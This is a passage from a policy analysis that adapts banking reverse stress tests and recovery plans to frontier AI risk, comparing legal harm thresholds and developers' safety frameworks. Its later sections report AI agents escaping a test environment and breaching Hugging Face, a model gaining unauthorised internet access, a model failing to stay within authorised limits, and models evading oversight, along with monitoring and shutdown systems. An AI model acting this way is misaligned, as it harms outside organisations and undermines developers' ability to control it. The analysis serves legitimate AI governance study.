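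According to FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*, the regulator approved the recovery plan UBS submitted in 2025, its first approval after a two-year suspension. The changes address several of the weaknesses described above. Moneycab's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* reports that UBS has adopted more conservative assumptions about asset sales and revised its triggers and the process for passing warnings up to managers. UBS has also analysed more crisis scenarios and improved its ability to produce valuations and cash estimates at short notice, much the same skill Citigroup lacked in 2023.

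FINMA also wants the legal power to choose between resolution strategies. Besides a bail-in, it could order the sale of the whole bank or of separate parts. This seems to be the right lesson from Credit Suisse, since the authorities had prepared one route in detail and took another. But each additional option takes work to prepare, and selling UBS whole would be difficult because no other Swiss bank is close to its size.

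FINMA now thinks that a bail-in could recapitalise UBS and let it keep operating, but only if the state also backed large emergency loans. The government's proposals of August 2026 would therefore require the most important banks to keep a minimum amount of collateral ready. UBS supports preparing collateral but opposes having to hold more liquid assets, citing its liquidity coverage ratio of 178.7%. This is a weak defence, because Credit Suisse failed despite a ratio of about 150%.

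The proposals would also let FINMA intervene earlier. UBS wants clearer grounds for intervention and the right to challenge decisions in court. The bank has a point, because an early intervention that becomes public could start a run. But court proceedings take months, which is too slow for a crisis like Credit Suisse's last one, which lasted days.

Switzerland is also changing how UBS must finance its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at $20bn and has financed that stake with $8bn of equity and $12bn of debt. If it has to sell the subsidiary for $10bn in a crisis, it loses $10bn, which is $2bn more than its equity in the stake. The sale would raise money under the recovery plan but leave the parent weaker. With $18bn of equity behind the stake, or 90% of its value, the parent could absorb the loss and still have $8bn of that equity left. Reuters' *Swiss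 parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS* reports that a committee of the lower house narrowly backed the 90% rule on 24 November 2026, after the upper house had supported it in September. UBS would need about $16bn more capital and says the rule would make it less competitive.

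## Defining failure when the harm falls outside the firm

Resolution plans protect outsiders only from the damage a bank's own collapse would do. Many firms can hurt people without collapsing. A reverse stress test that starts from the firm's failure will find such harm only if the firm has to pay for it.

Suppose an AI developer's assets exceed its debts by $100bn, and courts would make it pay 5% of any harm its model did to others. A disaster that cost outsiders $500bn would cost the developer $25bn, and it would survive. Only a disaster costing at least $2 trillion would bankrupt it, so a reverse stress test that started from insolvency would miss every smaller disaster. Above $2 trillion, the developer's loss would stop growing.

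### Four combinations

A disaster can ruin the firm, hurt outsiders, do both or do neither.

| | Outsiders badly harmed | Outsiders mostly unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fails | PG&E, 2018–19 | Barings, 1995 |
| Firm survives | Union Carbide, 1984 | Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2002 |

PG&E, a Californian electricity company, owned the power line that started the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people. California can make utilities pay for fires their equipment starts even if they were not careless, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy within three months, expecting more than $30bn of claims. A stress test centred on the firm could have identified this scenario, because the law made the company liable for the victims' losses. It could also have identified the collapse of Barings, a London bank that failed when a trader in Singapore lost more than £800m. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings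 for £1, and its depositors lost nothing.

The same test would have missed the Bhopal disaster. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470m in 1989 and stayed independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin liner as the only barrier. Nobody was hurt and the owner stayed in business, so a definition of failure based on the firm's accounts or the number of victims would exclude this event. But anyone working back from a nuclear accident to its possible causes would want to know how the lid got into that state.

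AI developers have had a mild version of the Union Carbide case, in which a firm harmed outsiders and survived. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI stayed in business, and by August it was rewriting its rules for handling dangerous models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

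### Impact tolerances in British finance

Regulators in several industries already define endpoints by the harm to people outside the firm. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system and locked out up to 1.9 million customers. TSB survived, but regulators later fined it £48.65m.

Since March 2022, British regulators have required banks, insurers and some other financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest disruption the firm could allow before the harm became intolerable. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, defines intolerable harm as harm that customers cannot easily recover from, such as a loss the firm cannot put right afterwards. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers the firm's soundness and, for the largest firms, the stability of the financial system, so one service can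 have two tolerances.

The firm lists the people, systems and suppliers that each service depends on. It then assumes a severe but plausible disruption and tests whether it could restore the service in time. For example, a bank might set a tolerance of two days for payments because after that some customers would miss their rent or run out of money for food. If ransomware disabled the bank's main and backup systems and rebuilding them took five days, the bank would exceed its tolerance by three days. It might lose only a few million pounds in fees, which would barely affect the result of a capital test.

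Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. That month, Parliament's Treasury Committee reported that nine large banks and building societies had suffered at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in about two years, an average of nearly four days each. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these outages exceeded a tolerance, because firms do not have to publish their tolerances. Firms also set their own tolerances. Supervisors can challenge a firm's choice, but a bank that needs five days to rebuild its systems has a reason to decide that harm becomes intolerable after five days.

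### Nuclear stress tests after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The European Union then had its nuclear operators reassess every plant. The endpoint they considered was a severe accident, in which the fuel overheats and radioactive material may escape.

Operators had to assume that the plant lost its safety functions one after another, however unlikely that was. Suppose a reactor loses its grid connection and then its diesel generators. Its batteries can run the cooling controls for eight hours, and the fuel begins to melt two hours after that. If the nearest mobile generator is 12 hours away, it will arrive too late to prevent the accident. The operator can fix this by keeping a generator on site, without estimating the chance of a flood that would disable the diesels. This method accounts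 for shared causes because operators assume that the safeguards have failed together, whatever the reason.

National regulators checked the operators' reports, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' conclusions. In October 2012 the European Commission announced that no plant needed to close for technical reasons. But at four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or cooling. The Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost between €10bn and €25bn.

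Environmental groups criticised the tests for leaving out terrorist attacks, which a separate group of officials considered in private. The tests also excluded the work of police, firefighters and health services outside the plant. They therefore showed how long a reactor could last without help, but not how many people would be harmed if it failed. Leaving out deliberate attacks would be much worse in an AI developer's tests, since many of the feared catastrophes begin with somebody trying to cause one.

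### Worst-case releases from American chemical plants

Since 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable substances to file a worst-case release analysis, which estimates harm beyond the site boundary. For a toxic gas, the analysis calculates how far the cloud would travel before thinning to a set concentration, below which most people could breathe it for an hour without serious lasting harm.

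The plant assumes that its largest vessel releases everything in ten minutes in still, stable weather, which keeps the cloud together. It can include only passive protection in the calculation, such as a wall around a tank, that works without people, machinery or power. It then draws a circle with a radius equal to the distance at which the cloud could still cause harm, and counts the people living inside. If the circle contains no homes or public places and the plant has had no recent accident with consequences off site, it faces lighter requirements.

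The Kuehne Chemical plant in New Jersey, which received chlorine in 90-ton rail cars, reported that a worst-case release could cause harm up to 14 miles away. About 12 million people lived within that distance. Such figures influenced some operators. Washington's main sewage plant replaced its chlorine with a safer chemical within months of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The population figure overstates the harm from any one release, because wind carries a cloud in one direction. A cloud covering a 20-degree wedge would reach an eighteenth of the circle, or about 670,000 people at Kuehne if the population were spread evenly. A more serious problem is that the rule covers only listed substances. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The company's plan had considered a leak of ammonia gas, which was listed, but ammonium nitrate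 was not on the list.

An AI developer could borrow the rule on passive protection by assessing what its model could do if its monitoring staff did not respond and its filters were switched off. But this worst case would look the same whether those safeguards were excellent or absent. For the same reason, the EPA also requires plants to analyze a more likely release scenario, in which they can count their active safeguards.

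### The numbers in AI laws and company policies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American state law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A cyberattack in which criminals used the model but directed each step themselves therefore appears to fall outside the definition, even if it killed more than 50 people.

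New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) adopts California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53 also started at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The opening findings of both laws explain why catastrophic risk matters, but not why the threshold should be 50 people.

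The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for how much harm makes a risk systemic. In its template for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises the Act's systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

OpenAI has two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses figures close to California's. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was still applying in September according to its *Path to Astra*, reserves "severe harm" for much larger disasters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard figure, and gives the British government's definition of a catastrophic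 event.

| Source | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1bn of property damage | One incident |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number | Effects that spread at scale |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 killed | $1bn of property damage | One incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated |
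| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | One event |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200bn, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times that of California's SB 53 for people and 200 times for money. A disaster that killed 1,000 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. OpenAI's legal framework mentions only deaths, although SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The framework's definition begins with "including", so it does not rule out injuries, but a reverse stress test that started from 50 deaths could miss an event that left 500 people permanently disabled.

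Most AI companies describe what a model can do instead of how much harm it could cause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of 12 developers' policies had capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers should also define risk tiers by capabilities. A developer cannot use a capability as the endpoint of a reverse stress test because it is a step towards a catastrophe, as a fall in house prices is a step towards a bank's failure.

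Two developers came closer to defining an endpoint. xAI's August 2025 policy defined catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. Meta's July 2025 policy started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back through their causes to the scenarios that could produce them, as a reverse stress test does, but it described the outcomes in words instead of numbers.

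### One threshold or a ladder

A single threshold puts all harms above it in the same category. Under SB 53, 51 deaths and 51 million deaths are both catastrophic. Likelihood grids have the same weakness. A developer that had to find a route to more than 50 deaths might describe a cyberattack on a hospital group and stop there, even though few of the safeguards against that attack would help against an engineered virus.

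Setting several endpoints, such as 50, 10,000 and 10 million deaths, would make the developer look for the causes of each. The endpoints should be far enough apart that the causes differ from one to the next. More endpoints mean more work, and the highest will produce the most speculative scenarios. But few events could kill 10 million people, so searching for their causes may take less time than searching for the causes of 50 deaths.

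The California and New York laws partly cover harm below 50 casualties. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any death or injury from the loss of control of a model, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law sets a further threshold above 50 casualties.

The limit to a "single incident" also causes trouble when harm is spread across many attacks. Suppose a model helps thieves steal $10m from each of 200 companies in separate attacks. The total loss is $2bn, but no single theft comes near $1bn. Lawyers could argue over whether this was one incident or 200, just as they argued over whether the World Trade Center attacks were one insured event or two. A developer could avoid the argument in its own test by counting all the harm that one cause, such as a flaw in one version of its model, produces in a year.

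### Deaths or money

California's law sets its thresholds at 50 people or $1bn, which works out to $20m a person. The Preparedness Framework's figures, read at their lowest, come to $100m a person. American government agencies value a prevented death at about $13m when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule. A law can reasonably use either measure to decide which events count, but in a reverse stress test, joining them with "or" lets the analyst choose the easier one. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10bn of damage, by a White House estimate, and is not known to have killed anyone. A developer could describe a repeat of it, exceed the law's damage threshold tenfold and never consider how its model might kill people.

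The test should therefore have separate endpoints for deaths and money. The money endpoint also needs a definition of loss. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4bn. Much of that was lost business, and lawyers could dispute whether lost business is "damage to, or loss of, property" under SB 53. It would clearly count as "economic damage" in OpenAI's wording.

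Some harms fit neither measure. A model that helped to rig an election might kill nobody and destroy nothing, but the harm would still fall within the EU's concern for fundamental rights and society. Nobody has a good way to quantify such harm. A developer could instead describe the endpoint in words, such as courts annulling a national election because of AI-generated fraud, since a reverse test needs a definite outcome more than a figure.

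### Harm done, or the point of no return

Deaths are easy to recognise but may come too late to be useful. Suppose an engineered virus kills 1% of those it infects, three weeks after infection, and the number of infections doubles every four days. When the fiftieth person dies, about 190,000 people have been infected, up from about 5,000 three weeks earlier.

The designers of the European nuclear tests faced the same choice and defined failure as damage to the fuel rather than deaths in nearby towns. An AI developer could define it as the theft of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. Another option is the point at which staff can no longer shut a model down. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a thief could hold a dangerous model for a year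 before the law treated the theft as an incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A point of no return, such as the theft of software, is harder to justify as an endpoint than the deaths that could follow. Most software thefts kill nobody, and a developer can reasonably object to a test that treats a theft as equal to a mass killing. The two kinds of endpoint work best in sequence. The analyst starts with the deaths and works back to the last moment at which somebody could have prevented them, then uses that moment as the endpoint of a second exercise to work out how the developer could have reached it.

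### One developer's harm, or everyone's

Suppose an attacker could get the same help from any of five companies' models. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully claim that its own model added nothing to the risk, even though the five models together might have made the attack possible.

Developers can compare a new model with a fixed point in the past or with the tools that exist when they release it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving the comparison forward each time can cause "risk creep". If the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1% and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the chance is 3%. But a fixed comparison can hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards.

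Some definitions already address part of this problem. OpenAI compares the help its models give novice weapon makers with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots), so a developer cannot excuse its model because a rival's model provides the same information.

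A reverse test should use the total harm as its endpoint, regardless of whose models contributed to it. Each developer can then ask how its own model might have played a part. Only a regulator or a joint body could add up the answers, as the ECB did with banks' mitigating actions. Developers have started to accept that they have a collective problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The company argued that developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially.

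### Who should choose

The developer knows its models best and can change an endpoint within weeks when it discovers a new danger. But it can also choose an endpoint that its current product will pass, since it profits from the product and other people would suffer most of the harm. It can also change its promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic first committed to pausing development if it could not implement adequate safeguards, and it substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

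A regulator can make results comparable by applying one endpoint to every developer. It has no product to sell, but it depends on the industry for information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a proposed federal framework in which "severe risk" triggers important duties but has no definition. Officials would develop the tests later, together with the companies they were measuring. SB 53 does set a numerical threshold, but it leaves developers to write their own policies for staying below it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The law requires a state department to reconsider each year which developers it covers, but not what counts as a catastrophe.

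The people who would be harmed have the strongest moral claim to decide what is intolerable. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, wrote that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires "inclusive public discourse". This is difficult in practice because a pandemic could harm anyone on earth, and most people cannot vote in California. People would also disagree with one another, since some might accept a higher risk in return for faster medical research.

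Legislators should probably set the endpoints for the largest harms, after asking the public through hearings or randomly chosen citizens' panels, and review them on a fixed timetable. Developers would then have to add earlier endpoints, such as the theft of their models' weights, based on what they know about their own models. Legislators can debate an endpoint such as a number of deaths in public, before the rules on secrecy are settled, because it would not help an attacker. The detailed routes to an AI-assisted attack would need more protection. In 1999 Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case analyses because terrorists might use them to choose targets, and these routes would need to be guarded at least as closely.

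## What has been proposed and done at frontier AI developers

After setting an endpoint, such as a number of deaths, developers still have to work out how a model could contribute to it, which is harder. Researchers have advised AI developers on this since at least 2023, and much of the advice comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### Methods from other industries

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed more than 100 techniques and recommended ten to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. In one of them, scenario analysis, a developer picks a few driving forces, such as how strict regulation becomes and whether rivals release their models openly, and combines their possible outcomes into every consistent scenario. Staff write a story for each scenario, discuss the risks it creates and plan for them. Koessler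 and Schuett also suggest an emergency version, in which staff list worst cases, such as a model leaking or escaping onto the internet, and write response plans.

The fishbone method works backward from an undesired event. Staff write the event at the head of a diagram, choose categories of causes, such as people, equipment and procedures, and keep asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. This is the closest of the ten methods to a reverse stress test. But the event need not be bad enough to count as failure, and some suggested events, such as a model seeking power, are only steps towards a catastrophe. The method is also poorly suited to causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between developers.

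Koessler and Schuett include neither stress testing nor reverse stress testing in their ten techniques or their appendix of rejected ones. They rejected value-at-risk partly because it covers only a firm's own financial losses, an objection that would not apply to a reverse stress test that started from deaths. They "strongly" recommend likelihood scoring, which they rate above scenario analysis and the fishbone method. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest scoring how vulnerable the safeguards are instead.

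*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller procedure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then models how harm could happen with event trees, which work forward from a first event, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure. These risk models link a measure of how dangerous the AI model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, to a measure of how well the safeguards work.

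Suppose a developer accepts at most a 0.5% annual chance that its model helps cause a catastrophe. Experts estimate that a model with a certain test score would create a 5% chance without safeguards, so the safeguards must stop at least 90% of attempts. If the next model raises the chance without safeguards to 10%, they must stop 95%. If the best available safeguards stop only 92%, the developer must pause development.

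The developer can settle most of this before it trains the model, when there is less commercial pressure to release it. But the result depends on the experts' estimates, for which no record exists. If the true chance without safeguards in the second case were 20%, safeguards that stopped 95% of attempts would leave a 1% chance, twice the tolerance, and the developer would still carry on. Campos and colleagues use the backward reasoning of a reverse stress test in their fault trees, but they do not name the method in their account of risk modelling.

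*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led survey, lists unsolved problems and who should work on them, and deliberately recommends no procedure. Its passages on fishbone diagrams and fault trees do not mention reverse stress tests. One of the open problems is how developers can systematically identify events that have never happened, since databases of past AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and favour incidents that attracted attention. Bank supervisors introduced reverse stress tests to address much the same problem.

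### What the EU and American states require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

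Under the safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They model each risk by writing scenarios of how the harm could occur. They also test the AI model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with limits they set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must also bring in independent evaluators unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is as safe as one that already complies.

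This is closer to stress testing than anything in American law, but each developer writes its own scenarios, as banks did before 2008, and doesn't have to start from an assumed catastrophe. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Code allows a developer to express its estimate as "unlikely" multiplied by "high", so the grid that rail operators use would be acceptable.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply, how they protect the model's weights and how they respond to incidents. The framework must also cover models they use internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. New York's amended RAISE Act has similar requirements. Neither law requires developers to write scenarios, run a stress test or promise to pause.

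California can fine a developer up to $1m for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a maximum of $600m for a developer with $20bn of turnover.

### What developers publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

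The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and both teams work mainly at SaferAI, a non-profit, so the scores measure distance from one organisation's ideal. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

Developers scored poorly on scenarios. None scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the others between 4% and 29%. Meta describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system carrying out an entire attack on a well-protected company network, and xAI breaks a weapons scenario into five steps. No developer published probabilities or severities for its scenarios.

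The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more evidence, including companies' testing, research and treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. Five of those companies are also in the other study.

| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
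|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

One sentence in the Index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its tables give a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The two studies' results differ most for Meta and Google DeepMind, because Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for written commitments, and Google DeepMind's contain many phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both studies rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score poorly.

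No frontier AI developer appears to have published a reverse stress test, although one may exist inside a company or under another name. Meta comes closest by working back from catastrophic outcomes, but its scenarios lack a timeline showing when staff would notice the danger and whether they could still stop it. Developers promise to "stress-test" their safeguards, which usually means attacking a safeguard to see whether it breaks. This is useful, but it tests one safeguard at a time and reveals little about shared causes that could defeat several together.

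Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes using them to demand stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

A reverse stress test could offset a weakness of safety cases, which is that the people preparing them may assume the system is safe. In a reverse stress test, they would have to start from a catastrophe and explain how it could happen. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe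 anyway.

Exercises are harder to judge from outside. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised exercises for emergencies such as the theft of model weights, and procedures for pausing training. These commitments are the closest any developer's published policy comes to a bank's recovery plan, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the results of the exercises.

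### Pause pledges and recovery triggers

Once a trigger is crossed, a bank's recovery plan gives its managers several options, while an AI developer's pause pledge usually gives only the option to stop.

Anthropic's original pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards had a clear trigger. The 2025 version already let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, and it now ties any pause partly to what its competitors are doing.

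There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's weakening of its pledge. If a careful developer stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones will soon have the best models and the most customers, and the world may be no safer. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If three developers each promise to stop only when the other two have stopped, none of them ever will, and many banks' recovery options have the same weakness.

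Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they would support a slowdown or pause if other companies joined. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depend on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on identical and verifiable terms. The offers do not define what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

A developer that makes a pledge also needs to calculate whether it could afford to keep it. Suppose a developer has $8bn in cash, earns $1.2bn a month and spends $2bn a month, mostly on computing contracts it must pay for whether or not it trains anything. If it stops training but keeps selling its existing models, it loses $0.8bn a month and runs out of cash in ten months. If it also has to withdraw its newest model, which brings in half its revenue, it loses $1.4bn a month and runs out in less than six.

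### Three interruptions at OpenAI

OpenAI interrupted its work three times in August and September 2026, which gives some evidence of how a developer behaves without a detailed plan.

| Interruption | What prompted it | Had OpenAI planned for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's growing hacking ability | Partly |
| 11-day halt to training and testing of its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | A model in training gained internet access that it should not have had | Apparently not |
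| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Largely |

In the version of its Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level of danger until it had suitable safeguards. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level for hacking, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. The framework therefore covered part of the August decision, but OpenAI was rewriting it at the time, which suggests that the old rules did not fit what had happened. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, which OpenAI would have had to consider in any realistic plan.

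A failure to contain a model caused the September halt, whereas OpenAI's published triggers concerned what a model could do. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would restart only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is a sensible condition, but OpenAI chose it after the event and gave no measurable test for meeting it. A bank's managers can also choose how to respond after a trigger, but they have already listed their options and estimated the costs.

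The shelved release came closest to following a plan, because OpenAI already reviewed models' safety before releasing them. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on, so this decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI would withdraw a model already in use.

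OpenAI responded faster in September than in July. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, it concluded on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible. In September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

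OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which its *Safety* news page dates to 9 November. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the September timings held, the alert, the start of the review and the shutdown would take about 19 minutes, not counting the time somebody needs to decide whether to order the shutdown.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the monitoring after studying the incident, so the replay shows that it would catch the same attack again but is much weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

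### Had anyone foreseen the incidents?

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models also breached three real organisations during badly configured safety tests, the earliest in April. In all of these cases, including OpenAI's, a test meant to measure how dangerous a company's models were caused harm itself. The nuclear industry has a precedent in the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded during a safety test.

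Researchers had described the general danger by 2023, when Koessler and Schuett suggested that developers apply the fishbone method to their own tests, asking how a model could exploit the procedure and whether the model was ever unobserved. SB 53, signed in 2025, required developers to manage the risk that models would evade oversight inside the company. OpenAI's framework listed the undermining of safeguards as something to track.

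Published scenarios were much less helpful. Meta had described an AI system attacking a company's network from start to finish, which is roughly what happened, but it had criminals in mind as the attackers. Developers tended to treat hacking by users and loss of control over models as separate risks, much as insurers had treated fires and air crashes before September 2001, but an agent that hacks a company during its developer's tests involves both hacking and loss of control.

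The incident also involved a shared cause, which scenarios can easily omit. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had misbehaved independently with a 1% probability, the expected number would have been 12. The agents were copies of similar models with similar goals, so a scenario with one misbehaving agent would have been much too mild.

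Testing before release could not have covered this gap, because the danger came from work inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI finished some external testing of its models only after broad internal use, and that other companies disclosed even less about this. Ziosi and colleagues warned in February that companies might have few rules for deciding when to use a new model internally.

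A reverse stress test might have done better. If OpenAI's staff had assumed that one of its models had broken into an outside company, they would have had to ask who was using the model at the time, and OpenAI's own testers would have been an obvious answer. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and staff who trusted the test environment might have rejected the scenario as implausible, as bank managers did before 2008.

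### Emergency plans and living wills

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers prepare a range of responses for when prevention fails, from restricting certain users to shutting a model down. These are an AI developer's equivalent of recovery options. The main difficulty is that shutting down a widely used model can also cause harm. If a hospital depends on the model to sort its emergency patients, the developer's plan needs a slower option or a substitute. None of these responses work once a model's weights are public.

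Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed *Coordinated pausing* to deal with competition. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work until there are adequate safeguards. This would solve the problem of conditional promises, because one company's result would trigger a pause by all of them. They point out that an agreement among competitors to stop working may break antitrust law. A developer could also avoid triggering a pause by testing less thoroughly, so the scheme would need outside evaluators.

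A living will for an AI developer would address a different danger, that the company runs out of money while holding something hazardous. American bankruptcy courts usually try to get as much as possible for creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the data of about 15 million customers became an asset to sell, and more than two dozen states sued over the sale. A dangerous model's weights could be put up for sale in the same way, after the staff who guard them have started to leave.

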